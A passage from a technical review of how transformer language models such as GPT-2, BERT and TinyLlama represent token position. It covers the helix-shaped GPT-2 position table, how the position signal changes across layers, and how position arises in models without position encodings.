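for small $k$. Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the share of the total is

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

In theory, the first component holds 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%, for a total of 83%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves. The proof assumes many more dimensions than steps, but GPT-2 has 768 dimensions for 1,024 positions, so these shares are only a rough guide for its position vectors.

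Three principal components capture 83% of the variance in a random walk, which encodes nothing, so Yedidia's figure of 90% for GPT-2 is not striking. BERT's table, with 23 to 28% in three components, differs more from a random walk on this measure than GPT-2's does. Evidence for the helix therefore has to come from other properties.

### What a random walk would not produce

The principal components of a random walk each have a different frequency, with the $k$-th following $\tfrac{1}{k}\cos(\pi k t/n)$. The first completes half a cycle over the whole sequence and the second completes a full one. Plotted against each other, they give a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Adding the third component bends the parabola into a twisted arc that could be mistaken for one turn of a helix. But a helix needs two components with the same frequency and equal variance, a quarter of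 a cycle apart, so that they trace a circle.

Stable rank reflects part of this difference. For a random walk it is $\pi^2/6$, or 1.64, because the first component holds four times as much variance as the second. Song and Zhong measured 2.05 for GPT-2 at the input over 512 positions, so the largest component holds 49% of the variance, compared with 61% for a random walk. The position means at the input are essentially the rows of the table, since the average token vector is much the same at every position. BERT's stable rank at the input is 9.19, and its largest component holds 11% of the variance.

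A value near 2 fits a circle, but other processes can also exceed 1.64. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied a walk with a constant pull towards the origin,

$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull. In many dimensions this walk drifts outwards until the pull balances the random steps, then wanders indefinitely at a distance of about $1/\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$ from the origin. Its variance is spread more evenly over the components than that of a free walk. So it can imitate both GPT-2's higher stable rank and the stable lengths that Gibson found, with no helix involved.

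Neither walk can easily reproduce the periodic similarity that Lukas Finnveden noticed between rows of GPT-2's table. For two points on a free walk, with $s$ earlier than $t$, the cosine similarity is about $\sqrt{s/t}$. For a walk with the pull, it is about $(1-\alpha)^{t-s}$ once the walk has settled. Both expressions fall steadily as the points move apart. In GPT-2 the similarity falls and then rises again, as do the dot products in the two-layer attention model. Computing a similarity does not involve PCA, so PCA cannot cause the rise. Rows on a coil would produce it, because positions one full turn apart point in similar directions.

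The waves that a Reddit user and Adam Scherlis saw in single coordinates do not depend on PCA either. A single coordinate of a random walk would instead look jagged and irregular. This evidence is weaker than the periodic similarity because they judged the plots by eye, but seeing waves would be an odd coincidence if the table contained none.

ALBERT's strongest frequencies are 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns. PCA of a generic smooth curve would favour the slowest waves in order (1 turn, then 2, then 3), so the gaps between ALBERT's frequencies suggest that training selected them.

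The same caution applies to the plots of GPT-2's first six components. Ning and colleagues found a clear pattern for every pair of components and took this as a sign that the pattern is high-dimensional. But a random walk would also show a clear curve in all fifteen plots, because each of its components is a clean wave. The plots show the middle layers, and how much of the input helix survives there is a separate question.

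### Why a curve and not a line

Yedidia had no firm explanation for the helix, but commenters on his post proposed several. The simplest is that coiling keeps the position vectors short while leaving neighbouring positions far enough apart for attention to distinguish them. Suppose neighbours must be at least one unit apart. On a straight line, 1,024 positions would span at least 1,023 units, so at least one end would lie more than 500 units from the origin. A helix with ten turns, spaced one unit apart, needs a radius of only about 16, and every position lies within about 17 units of its centre. The line would therefore have to curl up if training favours short vectors, or if long position vectors would overwhelm the token information.

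Layer normalisation makes a line even less suitable, because a layer must then distinguish positions mainly by direction. A straight line spans at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin, however long it is, so 1,024 positions along it would be less than 0.18 degrees apart on average. Positions far out along the line would all point in nearly the same direction. A curve that winds around the origin can turn through more than 180 degrees in total, which allows larger angles between neighbouring positions.

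Gibson gives a different reason for avoiding large differences in length. The vector entering the first attention part is the sum of a token vector $e$ and a position vector $p$, divided (roughly) by the length of the sum. The two are close to perpendicular in GPT-2, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.15, so this length is about

$$\|e + p\| \approx \sqrt{\|e\|^2 + \|p\|^2}$$

Suppose the token vector has length 1 and the position vector $p$ grows from length 1 to length 3 over the text. After normalisation, the token's contribution would shrink from 0.71 to 0.32, so the same word would carry less than half as much weight late in the text as early on. Keeping $\|p\|$ constant avoids this. Position vectors spaced along a straight line cannot all have the same length, but they nearly can on a circle or a shallow coil around the origin.

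The last argument, based on relative position, supports a helix over a straight line only in combination with a limit on length or the effects of layer normalisation. On a helix, moving $k$ tokens along always means turning through the same angle and sliding the same distance along the axis. One fixed transformation can therefore pick out "the token $k$ places back" at any position, which is useful for attention. A straight line also has this property, because moving $k$ tokens along it always means sliding the same distance. One commenter described a line as a helix that does not curve, and argued that it would be a coincidence if training arrived at exactly that case.

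A helix may not be necessary for measuring the distance between repeated tokens. The post *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* describes a mechanism that GPT-2 appears to use to do this, and a simplified version of the mechanism requires only that positions lie on some smooth curve.

In BERT, differences in which words appear at each position explain little of the geometry of the learned position vectors, at least directly. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) compared the distance between each pair of position vectors with the difference between the word distributions at those two positions. The correlation was only 0.168, which corresponds to less than 3% of the variation.

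### A similar curve for counting characters

The best evidence on what a curved representation can do comes from a study of character position. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails or source code. This requires tracking how many characters the model has written since the last line break. That count differs from token position because tokens vary in length and the count restarts with every line. The model also has to compute the count, since it can't look it up in a table.

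Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the residual-stream vectors after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components hold 95% of the variance among these averages. The first three show a twisting curve much like a helix, and the next three show a more complicated twist. As with GPT-2's position means, the percentage covers only variance among the averages, so it doesn't measure how much of the residual stream's total variance the signal explains.

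The model stores the character count along a curve, although a linear regression on the residual stream predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The regression needs only one direction in which the curve increases overall, and many curves have one, so a high $R^2$ does not show that the count is stored along a line.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses these dimensions. They took a passage with 42 characters on its current line and replaced the part of the vectors that represents the count with the average for another count. Changing only this six-dimensional part was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the subspace harmed predictions mainly where a line break came next. These results are evidence that the model uses the subspace, which a PCA plot cannot provide, and they address the random-walk objection for this curve more directly than any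 comparison of variances could.

Gurnee and colleagues' explanation for the curve overlaps with the commenters' ideas about GPT-2. A straight line would either have to be very long or place neighbouring counts too close together, and normalisation would make this worse. They also argue that a curve helps an attention head detect when the current count is approaching the line width. The head compares the two through a dot product. If each were a single number, the product would keep growing as the count increased, with no peak where the two nearly match. On a curve, the head can rotate one representation relative to the other so that the dot product peaks when only a few characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this, each with a different offset.

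The extra twists also have a geometric explanation. Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to those of nearby counts and perpendicular to the rest, but 150 counts would need about 150 dimensions for that. With only five or six dimensions, the similarity between two counts drops below zero as the distance between them grows, then rises above zero again further out, a pattern engineers call ringing. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. They cite GPT-2's learned position vectors as one of the earliest known examples of the same pattern.

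The attention heads that compare counts need a curve that a single linear map can slide along itself. Not every rippling curve has this property, but one built from pairs of sines and cosines does. Such waves capture at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, which capture the most possible. The match is imperfect partly because the model represents large counts more coarsely than small ones.

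*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) turns the observation into a training method. It adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and trains them only to move the average vector for each character count $v$ towards the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi v}{T},\; \frac{v}{T}\right)$$

on an ideal helix with period $T$, without rewarding correct line breaks. The averages came to fit the helix with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and the model improved. But copying the tidier helix into the original model was not enough to reproduce the gain. Copying activations within a low-dimensional subspace, or from later layers, recovered much of it. The neat shape seems to help, though apparently together with other changes that the training brings about.

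### Models trained on addition

Song and Zhong tested whether smooth position curves appear regardless of the training data, as they should if they came simply from the transformer's design. They trained a four-layer transformer only on sums such as "a+b=c", written character by character with numbers of 5 to 10 digits. It solved more than 99% of new problems of those lengths, but its position means do not form a smooth curve. Their similarity grid breaks into patches with abrupt edges, so they scored only about 50% for smoothness. A version with rotary encoding had the same broken pattern.

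A model trained on addition gains little from treating neighbouring positions alike. It must match each digit with the corresponding digit of the other number, which may be ten characters away, while the adjacent character can be a plus sign. In ordinary prose, nearby words tend to matter most and exact position rarely matters, so position vectors that vary smoothly do the model little harm and make it easy to attend to nearby words.

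The format of the problems may cause part of the broken pattern. The plus sign can appear only at certain positions, so the averages at those positions include it more often and can jump for that reason alone. Song and Zhong found similar breaks in the attention scores, which shows that the breaks affect the model's computations too, but the scores also depend on the characters.

The model did badly on shorter numbers, getting 32.6% of one-digit sums right and between 8 and 11.1% of sums with two to four digits. The rotary version got between 13.4 and 38.5% right across the same lengths. Song and Zhong suspect that the lack of smoothness is an inherent obstacle to handling new lengths. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because it includes no addition model with smooth position structure to compare against, and a model never trained on one-digit sums could fail for many other reasons.

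## How the position component changes from layer to layer

Song and Zhong measured GPT-2 at the input and after each of its twelve layers, so their tables show how far into the network position remains a larger component than content. They did the same for BERT, which also has twelve layers but lets each token attend to both earlier and later tokens.

In the table below, layer 0 is the input. The ratio is the top-direction ratio, which compares position's widest direction with the widest direction of all the centred vectors. The stable rank, measured here on web text, is roughly the number of dimensions that the position means fill.

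| Layer | Ratio, GPT-2, web text | Ratio, GPT-2, code | Ratio, BERT, web text | Stable rank, GPT-2 | Stable rank, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 2.05 | 9.19 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.92 | 7.63 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.91 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.89 | 4.73 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.88 | 4.10 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.88 | 3.53 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.88 | 3.16 |
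| 7 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 1.90 | 2.84 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 2.46 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 1.96 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 2.02 | 2.18 |
| 11 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 2.24 | 2.22 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 1.49 | 2.15 |

### Where position loses its lead in GPT-2

The squared ratios compare variances. For GPT-2 on web text, they are 0.95 at layer 8, 0.71 at layer 9, 0.40 at layer 10, 0.23 at layer 11 and 0.006 at layer 12.

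Each square is also an upper limit on how much position contributes to the first principal component. If $u$ is the direction of that component, position's part of the variance along it is $u^\top C_{\mathrm{pos}}\,u$, which cannot exceed position's variance along its own widest direction. Therefore

$$\frac{u^\top C_{\mathrm{pos}}\,u}{\lambda_1(C)} \le \frac{\lambda_1(C_{\mathrm{pos}})}{\lambda_1(C)} = (\text{top-direction ratio})^2$$

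At layer 10, at least 60% of the variance along the first component comes from something other than position, so position no longer leads. At layer 9, a content direction may already have overtaken position, or the first component may still be position's widest direction with some content variance added. After losing the lead, position could remain the second or third component for some layers. At layer 11, the variance along position's widest direction is at least 23% of the variance along the first component. At layer 12, this lower bound falls to 0.6%.

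The depth of the crossover depends on the text. On Wikipedia articles it comes at the same depth as on web text, with a ratio of 0.68 at layer 10. On source code from GitHub, the decline starts at layer 4, and by layer 6 position accounts for less than half of the variance along the first component. The stable rank on code stays between 1.89 and 2.05 up to layer 10, so the shape of the position signal seems to change little, and a stronger content direction is the likelier cause of the earlier decline. One candidate is indentation, which GPT-2 encodes largely as separate space tokens, but Song and Zhong did not identify the direction.

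The GPT-2 sequences covered only half of the model's 1,024 positions, which could affect both measures. If positions drift steadily along some axis, doubling the range quadruples the variance along that axis, while the variance around a circle stays about the same. Position might therefore remain the leading component through more layers in full-length texts. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so its figures cover the whole range.

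Ning and colleagues, who used all 1,024 positions, saw a wave in every layer, including the late layers where Song and Zhong's ratios are low. They averaged over 128 passages, which explains the difference. At layer 11, the variance along the first component is about four times the largest variance due to position. If all the variance along the first component came from differences between passages, averaging would reduce it to about 3% of the largest variance due to position, and the wave would stand out.

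### BERT gains a leading position direction

In BERT, by contrast, position accounts for at most 22% of the variance along the first component at the input. This share rises to 98% at layer 5 and falls to 60% at the final layer. On code, it never exceeds 79%.

Part of the climb comes from position variance collecting in fewer directions, since the stable rank falls from 9.2 to 3.5 over the same layers. Multiplying the squared ratio by the stable rank removes this effect, because it gives the total position variance divided by the largest variance in any direction:

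$$(\text{top-direction ratio})^2 \times \text{stable rank} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(C_{\mathrm{pos}})}{\lambda_1(C)}$$

The result rises from 2.0 at the input to 3.4 at layer 5. By this measure, position variance grows by a factor of 1.7 relative to the strongest direction, and the remaining factor of 2.6 comes from that variance concentrating in fewer directions. BERT's layers must either strengthen position or weaken the strongest content direction, since carrying the input vectors forward unchanged would do neither.

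### What the stable ranks imply about shape

In GPT-2, the direction along which the position means vary most accounts for 49 to 53% of their variance from the input to layer 10. This share is consistent with a loop but not with a nearly straight line, and a loop would be expected if the circular part of the input helix persisted. In the last layer, the share rises to 67% on web text and 90% on code, so the little position signal that remains on code lies close to a line.

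In BERT, the first principal component's share of the variance rises from 11% at the input to 46% at layer 10. That is close to GPT-2's share, even though the two models' position embedding tables look very different.

The weaker directions persist across layers, though their number changes. Song and Zhong counted how many singular values of the position means stand out from noise. BERT has 15 at the input, 18 at layer 2, 9 at layers 6 and 7, and 13 at the end. GPT-2 has 15 at the input, 9 at layers 10 and 11, and 12 at the end.

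### Does the residual connection preserve the curve?

The simplest explanation for the similar shapes is the residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output and so would carry the input curve forward.

Song and Zhong argue that the vectors change too much across layers for the residual connection alone to explain the consistent geometry. They gave GPT-2 a sequence of 512 random tokens and compared the whole vectors at different layers. The average length was 10.9 times its input value after the first layer and 109.8 times after the last. The cosine similarity between the input vectors and those at any later layer was close to zero.

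In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream vectors grow about 4.5% longer per layer through most of the network, probably because of layer normalisation. Each layer receives only a rescaled copy of the stream, so it cannot easily write the exact negative of something it should remove. It is easier to add a longer vector that makes the old one relatively small.

But this growth can itself produce the near-zero cosines. Suppose the layers add a vector $a$ at right angles to the input vector $h_0$. Then

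$$\cos(h_0,\, h_0 + a) = \frac{\|h_0\|}{\|h_0 + a\|}$$

An elevenfold increase in length gives a cosine of 0.09, and a 110-fold increase gives 0.009, even though the original vector is still there in full. If $a$ were the same for every token, subtracting the mean would remove it and leave identical position means at every layer. Song and Zhong would have measured the same growth and cosines even if the residual connection alone had preserved the curve.

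GPT-2 has a large offset of this kind. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports an average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If each vector is a shared offset plus an independent deviation, a cosine of 0.6 means that the offset makes up about 60% of the squared length. For vectors eleven times as long as at the input, the remaining 40% corresponds to deviations about seven times as long as the input vectors. This estimate is rough because it combines ordinary text with random tokens, but it suggests that a shared offset explains only part of the growth.

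A few coordinates with extreme values can also distort cosine similarities. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) found such coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa and identified them as a major reason the vectors in these models resemble each other. It traced them to the position embeddings and layer normalisation, so discarding these coordinates might also discard some of the position signal.

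Outlier coordinates also affect PCA. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) compared the plane of the first two principal components in the middle layer with the plane of the two coordinates with the largest values. In five of the six GPT-2 and Pythia models, the two planes shared nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.93. This need not contradict Song and Zhong, who left out the first token, where extreme values are most common.

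Song and Zhong's plots of the position means support their conclusion better than the cosines do. They had to rescale the plots because the principal components grow dramatically in scale from layer to layer. The residual connection passes a vector on at its original length, so if the position curve itself grows, later layers must be adding position signal of their own.

### Whether the directions stay the same

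The added signal could lie along the original directions or along new ones. The shape of the curve doesn't show which, because if a layer gives similar outputs for neighbouring positions, those outputs will form a smooth curve in whichever directions the layer writes them.

A better test would compare the planes that contain most of the position signal at different layers. If the columns of $V_a$ and the columns of $V_b$ each form an orthonormal basis for one of the planes, the singular values of $V_a^\top V_b$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the planes. Both cosines are 1 if the planes coincide and typically around 0.05 for two random planes in 768 dimensions. Subtracting each layer's mean first would keep a shared offset from affecting the result.

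*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) applied this kind of test to another set of directions in Google's Gemma 2 2B. These directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors down into learned directions, and each was active on more than a tenth of tokens. The spaces they spanned formed separate clusters in the early, middle and late layers. Spaces spanned by randomly chosen, less active directions were almost perpendicular between every pair of layers.

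A large new signal could take over the two directions of greatest variance while the original position signal remained, so the angles alone would not show whether the original was lost. To check, one could project the later position means onto the input plane and see whether they keep their original size there.

Less direct evidence suggests that the position signal rotates partially between layers. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) estimated how far GPT-2 large rotates the directions that carry information in its residual stream. The median rotation in the first layer was 56 degrees, which is large but well short of a right angle. This measurement covers all kinds of information, so position directions may rotate more or less.

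Ning and colleagues fitted a single PCA to all layers, so the waves in their plot share the same two axes. The planes containing each layer's position curve must overlap to some extent, because two axes could not show a wave in every layer if the planes were all perpendicular to one another. The plot does not show how much they overlap.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, tested directly whether later layers use the original vectors. The first feed-forward part of GPT-2 small roughly turns a position vector $p_t$ into

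$$p_t + \mathrm{FFN}_1(p_t)$$

The residual connection supplies the first term and the feed-forward part adds the second. The formula leaves out attention and normalisation, but across inputs of 40 tokens, its prediction had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with the position vector's actual effect on the stream after the feed-forward part. At the first position, the similarity was above 0.99.

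They then exchanged the position signals of the first two tokens after this step and measured the attention sink, the heavy attention that later tokens pay to the first one. Exchanging only the raw vectors left the sink at 99% of its usual strength, while exchanging the rewritten vectors reduced it to 6%. For this behaviour, later layers rely almost entirely on the first layer's rewritten position vector rather than the original. The first position is an outlier in GPT-2's table, so the result may not hold for the rest of the helix.

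Wang checked whether the weights of GPT-2's attention heads use the original position directions. Heads in the second and third layers overlap with the position table more than chance would predict, while almost all other heads, including those in the first layer, overlap less. The later heads may get position from new directions, or they may have learned to ignore a strong signal they do not need.

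Wang also deleted the plane spanned by the position table's two main directions from the stream before every layer and before the output. On sequences of 256 tokens, this raised GPT-2 small's loss by 0.4 nats per token, which lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token by about a third. Deleting a random plane raised the loss by 0.1. In the medium and large models, deleting the position plane raised the loss no more than deleting a random one. These models must either keep useful position information elsewhere or need little of it for ordinary text.

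### Why position fades in the last layer

In GPT-2's last layer, the ratio is low enough to usefully limit the position share, the fraction of total variance that the position means explain. The total variance is at least as large as the variance along the first component, so the position share cannot exceed the squared ratio times the stable rank. At layer 12 this product is 0.008 on web text, so position explains less than 1% of the variance there. It explains less than 2% on code and Wikipedia articles. At layer 11 the limit is 52%, which is too loose to be informative.

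Song and Zhong suggest that the model no longer needs position at this point, because the last vectors directly determine its prediction. They also mention training artifacts as a possible cause. Their main suggestion is reasonable, because the output depends on which word should come next, and a signal shared by every text at position 300, for example, seldom helps to choose that word.

Even if the model no longer needs position, that does not explain why the position signal disappears. GPT-2 scores possible next words by comparing the final vector with the token vectors it uses at the input, which are nearly perpendicular to the position vectors. If the position signal still lay along its original directions, leaving it in place would have little effect on the scores.

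The last layer may add so much content that position becomes small by comparison. Ning and colleagues found a sharp jump in vector length in the final block of both GPT-2 and Llama. If position variance stayed constant between layers 11 and 12, the largest variance would have to grow about 41-fold to produce the observed drop, a 6.4-fold increase in typical distance from the mean. The ratios alone cannot distinguish this growth from active removal of position information.

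BERT also predicts words from its last-layer vectors, but its ratio at that layer is still 0.60. BERT passes these vectors through another small network before scoring words, so it may discard position in that network.

GPT-2 applies a final layer normalisation before scoring words, and Song and Zhong do not specify whether they took their last measurement before or after it. If the position signal is still concentrated in the small set of coordinates it occupies at the input, low gains on those coordinates could explain much of the drop.

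## How position arises in models without position vectors

Position turns up in the residual stream even in models that add no position vectors to it. The extreme case is a model that receives no position information of any kind. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained such models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and compared them with models that differed only in having an encoding. On held-out text from the Pile, a large English collection, the largest model reached a perplexity of 13.10. The same model scored 13.05 with learned position vectors, 12.93 with sinusoids and 12.51 with ALiBi. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.)

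Haviv and colleagues then trained small probe networks to read each token's position from the residual stream. At the first layer the probes did no better than chance, but within four layers they could estimate where tokens were in the text. By the middle of the network they did about as well as probes on the model with learned position vectors. Their estimates were precise near the start of a text and became less precise further on. Shuffling the tokens before a prediction raised the loss from about 4 to about 11. The model therefore relies on word order, although this test can't show whether it uses absolute position.

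Training without position vectors fails when tokens can attend in both directions. A BERT-style model trained this way reached a perplexity of 147, compared with about 4 for versions with a position encoding. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that causal models work without position vectors because the causal mask lets them estimate how many tokens come before the current one.

### What averaging does to the spread

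In the first layer of such a model, the values that attention averages depend only on the tokens. Suppose that these values are independent, with mean $u$ and covariance $S$, and that token $t$ attends equally to itself and its $t-1$ predecessors. Its attention output is then

$$o_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} v_j$$

The mean of this output is the same at every position:

$$\mathbb{E}[o_t] = \frac{1}{t}\cdot t\,u = u$$

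The covariance is not. Different values are independent, so only the $t$ terms with $j = k$ survive:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(o_t) = \frac{1}{t^2}\sum_{j,k}\mathrm{Cov}(v_j, v_k) = \frac{1}{t^2}\cdot t\,S = \frac{S}{t}$$

Position changes the variance of the outputs but not their mean, which is zero at every position. The position share and the top-direction ratio would therefore also be zero, even though outputs at the first token have a hundred times the variance of outputs at the hundredth.

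*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) derives this $1/t$ law for an untrained transformer. Equal attention is a good approximation in such a model. With GPT-2's size and initial weights, the attention scores have a variance of only 0.0079, so typical weights differ by about 9%. The law also explains why BERT needs position vectors, because each of its tokens averages over all $L$ tokens in the text, which gives a covariance of $S/L$ everywhere.

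At the first token, attention returns a single value vector, unmixed with any others. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) argues that this contributes to the extreme activations at the first position, regardless of which token is there.

Real text breaks the independence assumption, because tokens in one passage share a topic. If any two values from the same text have covariance $B$, the sum gains $t(t-1)$ further terms and the result becomes

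$$\mathrm{Cov}(o_t) = B + \frac{S-B}{t}$$

The scatter still shrinks along the text, but it levels off at $B$ instead of falling towards zero.

A layer receives one vector per token, however, and a single vector has no variance. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, point out that Chi and colleagues left this problem unsolved. A layer could use the vector's length instead, because the squared distance of $o_t$ from the mean has an expected value proportional to $1/t$. If the variance is spread evenly over 768 coordinates, the squared distance typically stays within about 5% of that value. The expected values at neighbouring positions differ by a fraction of about $1/t$, so a single output separates neighbours poorly after about the 20th token. This is consistent with Haviv and colleagues' probes, which estimate position less precisely for later tokens.

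The signal survives layer normalisation, even though it consists of vector length, because the residual connection adds the token's own vector before normalisation, and that vector's size is the same at every position. With Chi and colleagues' settings, the token's own vector contributes 0.4% of the sum's expected squared length at position 1 and 68% at position 512. Normalisation rescales the sum but keeps these proportions.

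To check that the signal is readable, Chi and colleagues fed random vectors to an untrained model and trained a probe to predict position from its outputs. The probe's average error was below 128 tokens, the error from always guessing the middle of a 512-token sequence, and it fell as they added layers. In a full model they then trained on web text, the lowest layer kept both the near-equal attention and the shrinking variance, while the higher layers departed from both.

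### What moves the mean

The calculation above assumes that values have the same mean at every position and that attention weights are equal. If either assumption fails, the position means can differ.

A start marker breaks the first one. If the first token is always the same marker, with value $v_1$, then equal attention gives

$$\mathbb{E}[o_t] = \frac{v_1 + (t-1)\,u}{t} = u + \frac{v_1-u}{t}$$

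The position means now lie along a straight line, so their stable rank is exactly 1. They are very unevenly spaced. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the first four account for about 87% of the variance among the means, and the later ones cluster near $u$.

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that there are weights with which the first layer of a model without positional encodings can recover every token's absolute position. With suitable weights, later layers can then use these positions to compute attention scores that depend on the distance between tokens. The theorems don't establish whether training finds such weights.

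Unequal attention can move the mean even without a marker. Zican Dong and colleagues prove this in an appendix to *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, where they object that earlier proofs rely on equal attention, which real models do not have. Their construction uses a head that prefers certain values regardless of the query. In a simplified version, each token has a number $x_j$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. This number serves as both its value and its attention score:

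$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j x_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{t} e^{x_k}}$$

For a standard normal variable, the average of $x f(x)$ equals the average of the derivative $f'(x)$. The derivative of $w_j$ with respect to $x_j$ is $w_j(1-w_j)$, and the weights sum to one, so

$$\mathbb{E}[o_t] = \sum_{j}\mathbb{E}\big[w_j(1-w_j)\big] = 1 - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} w_j^2\Big]$$

At the first token the only weight is 1, and the mean is 0. At the second token attention can give more weight to the larger of two numbers, and the mean rises to 0.36. By the hundredth it is about 0.97, and the remaining gap to 1 shrinks roughly as $2.7/t$. Dong and colleagues simulated their own version on 10,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens and found the same steep rise and plateau. The mechanism also works with rotary encoding, because the slowest pair of coordinates turns by only about 0.2 radians, or 12 degrees,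 over 2,048 tokens, which is too little to disrupt this weighting.

A marker and a preference for certain values both spread out the means of the first few positions and leave the others bunched together.

### How the signal spreads from the first tokens

To study this in practice, Dong and colleagues trained six variants of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 50 billion further tokens each, with a context length of 2,048 tokens. In three variants, every token could attend to all earlier ones, and the position encoding was rotary, ALiBi or absent. The other three restricted attention to a window of recent tokens. Two of these had no position encoding, with windows of 512 and 80 tokens, and the third combined a 512-token window with rotary encoding. For each variant, the researchers averaged the vectors at each position over 32,000 text samples.

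In a PCA plot, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct means after the first layer. After the seventh, the means were spread evenly over all positions. Dong and colleagues conclude that only the initial tokens carry position information after one layer. This may be too strong, because under the $1/t$ pattern later means also differ, but by amounts too small to see on a plot scaled to the first few.

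Later layers can stretch out these small differences by attending to the first token. Suppose a head gives the first token a score that is higher by $s$ than the score of every other token. The softmax then gives it the weight

$$w_{t1} = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + t - 1}$$

This weight falls to one half at $t = 1 + e^s$, which is position 21 for $s = 3$ and position 404 for $s = 6$. Several heads with different values of $s$ would therefore respond to different stretches of the text, and their combined outputs could separate positions that the first layer leaves close together. Dong and colleagues did not test this formula, but it matches their account of the first tokens as anchors for the rest.

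They tested that account by removing parts of the values at chosen tokens and measuring the effect on perplexity. The table gives perplexity after removing the first four tokens' values entirely, after subtracting only the position means from those values, and after subtracting the position means from later tokens' values. The later tokens were roughly 4 to 256 in the first two TinyLlama rows and 32 to 256 in the others.

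| Model | Unchanged | First four: values removed | First four: position means removed | Later tokens: position means removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, no encoding | 7.56 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | 10.23 |
| TinyLlama, rotary | 6.06 | 11.98 | over 1,000 | 6.11 |
| TinyLlama design, no encoding from the start | 11.03 | 225 | over 1,000 | 21.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.74 | 16.27 | over 1,000 | 6.60 |
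| Yi-9B | 7.08 | 8.03 | over 1,000 | 6.52 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 9.51 | 217 | 7.98 |

The third row shows a model that Dong and colleagues trained without any position encoding from the beginning. They trained it because the TinyLlama checkpoint had already learned to use rotary encoding, so a variant that lost it halfway might behave unusually. The first four tokens mattered most in the new model too, but removing the position means of later tokens still nearly doubled its perplexity.

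In the models without positional encoding, removing the entire values of just the first four tokens is enough to ruin performance. Removing only their content and keeping the positional part raises TinyLlama's perplexity only from 7.56 to 8.20. These results strongly support the idea that the first tokens act as positional anchors in these models.

The evidence that models use position information in the values is weaker for the rotary models. Removing the values entirely does little harm to their predictions, yet subtracting only the position mean destroys them. If the damage came only from missing position information, removing the values should do at least as much harm. Heavy attention to the first token explains the result better. Subtracting the position mean from that token's value leaves the average value of all tokens, and attention then adds much of that average to every later token.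 When the value is removed entirely, attention to the first token adds nothing to later tokens.

Dong and colleagues also compared the later tokens' average vectors before and after each removal. Removing the first four tokens' values lowered the cosine similarity to −0.16 in the TinyLlama model without positional encoding, but it stayed at 0.84 in the rotary version and at 0.98 in Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B. These vectors include the global mean, which all positions share. A large global mean keeps the cosine high even if the differences between positions vanish, so the high figures are weak evidence that the position signal survived.

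The windowed models give cleaner evidence for where the signal starts. With a window of 512 tokens, a vector at layer $l$ can depend only on roughly the last $512\,l$ tokens. Vectors further than that from the start of the text cannot depend on it, so their averages should be the same at every position. Dong and colleagues took one of these distant average vectors as a reference and counted the positions whose average vector had a cosine similarity below 0.99 with it. After the first layer, only the initial tokens fell below this threshold. The count then grew by 512 with each layer, as fast as the window allows. At that rate, the signal reaches all 2,048 positions in about five layers.

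Plots of the position means after the first layer of Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B look like TinyLlama's. A few early tokens are distinct and the rest are close together. All three models use rotary encoding, so these plots extend the finding to larger models but not to other encodings.

### The causal mask alongside rotary encoding

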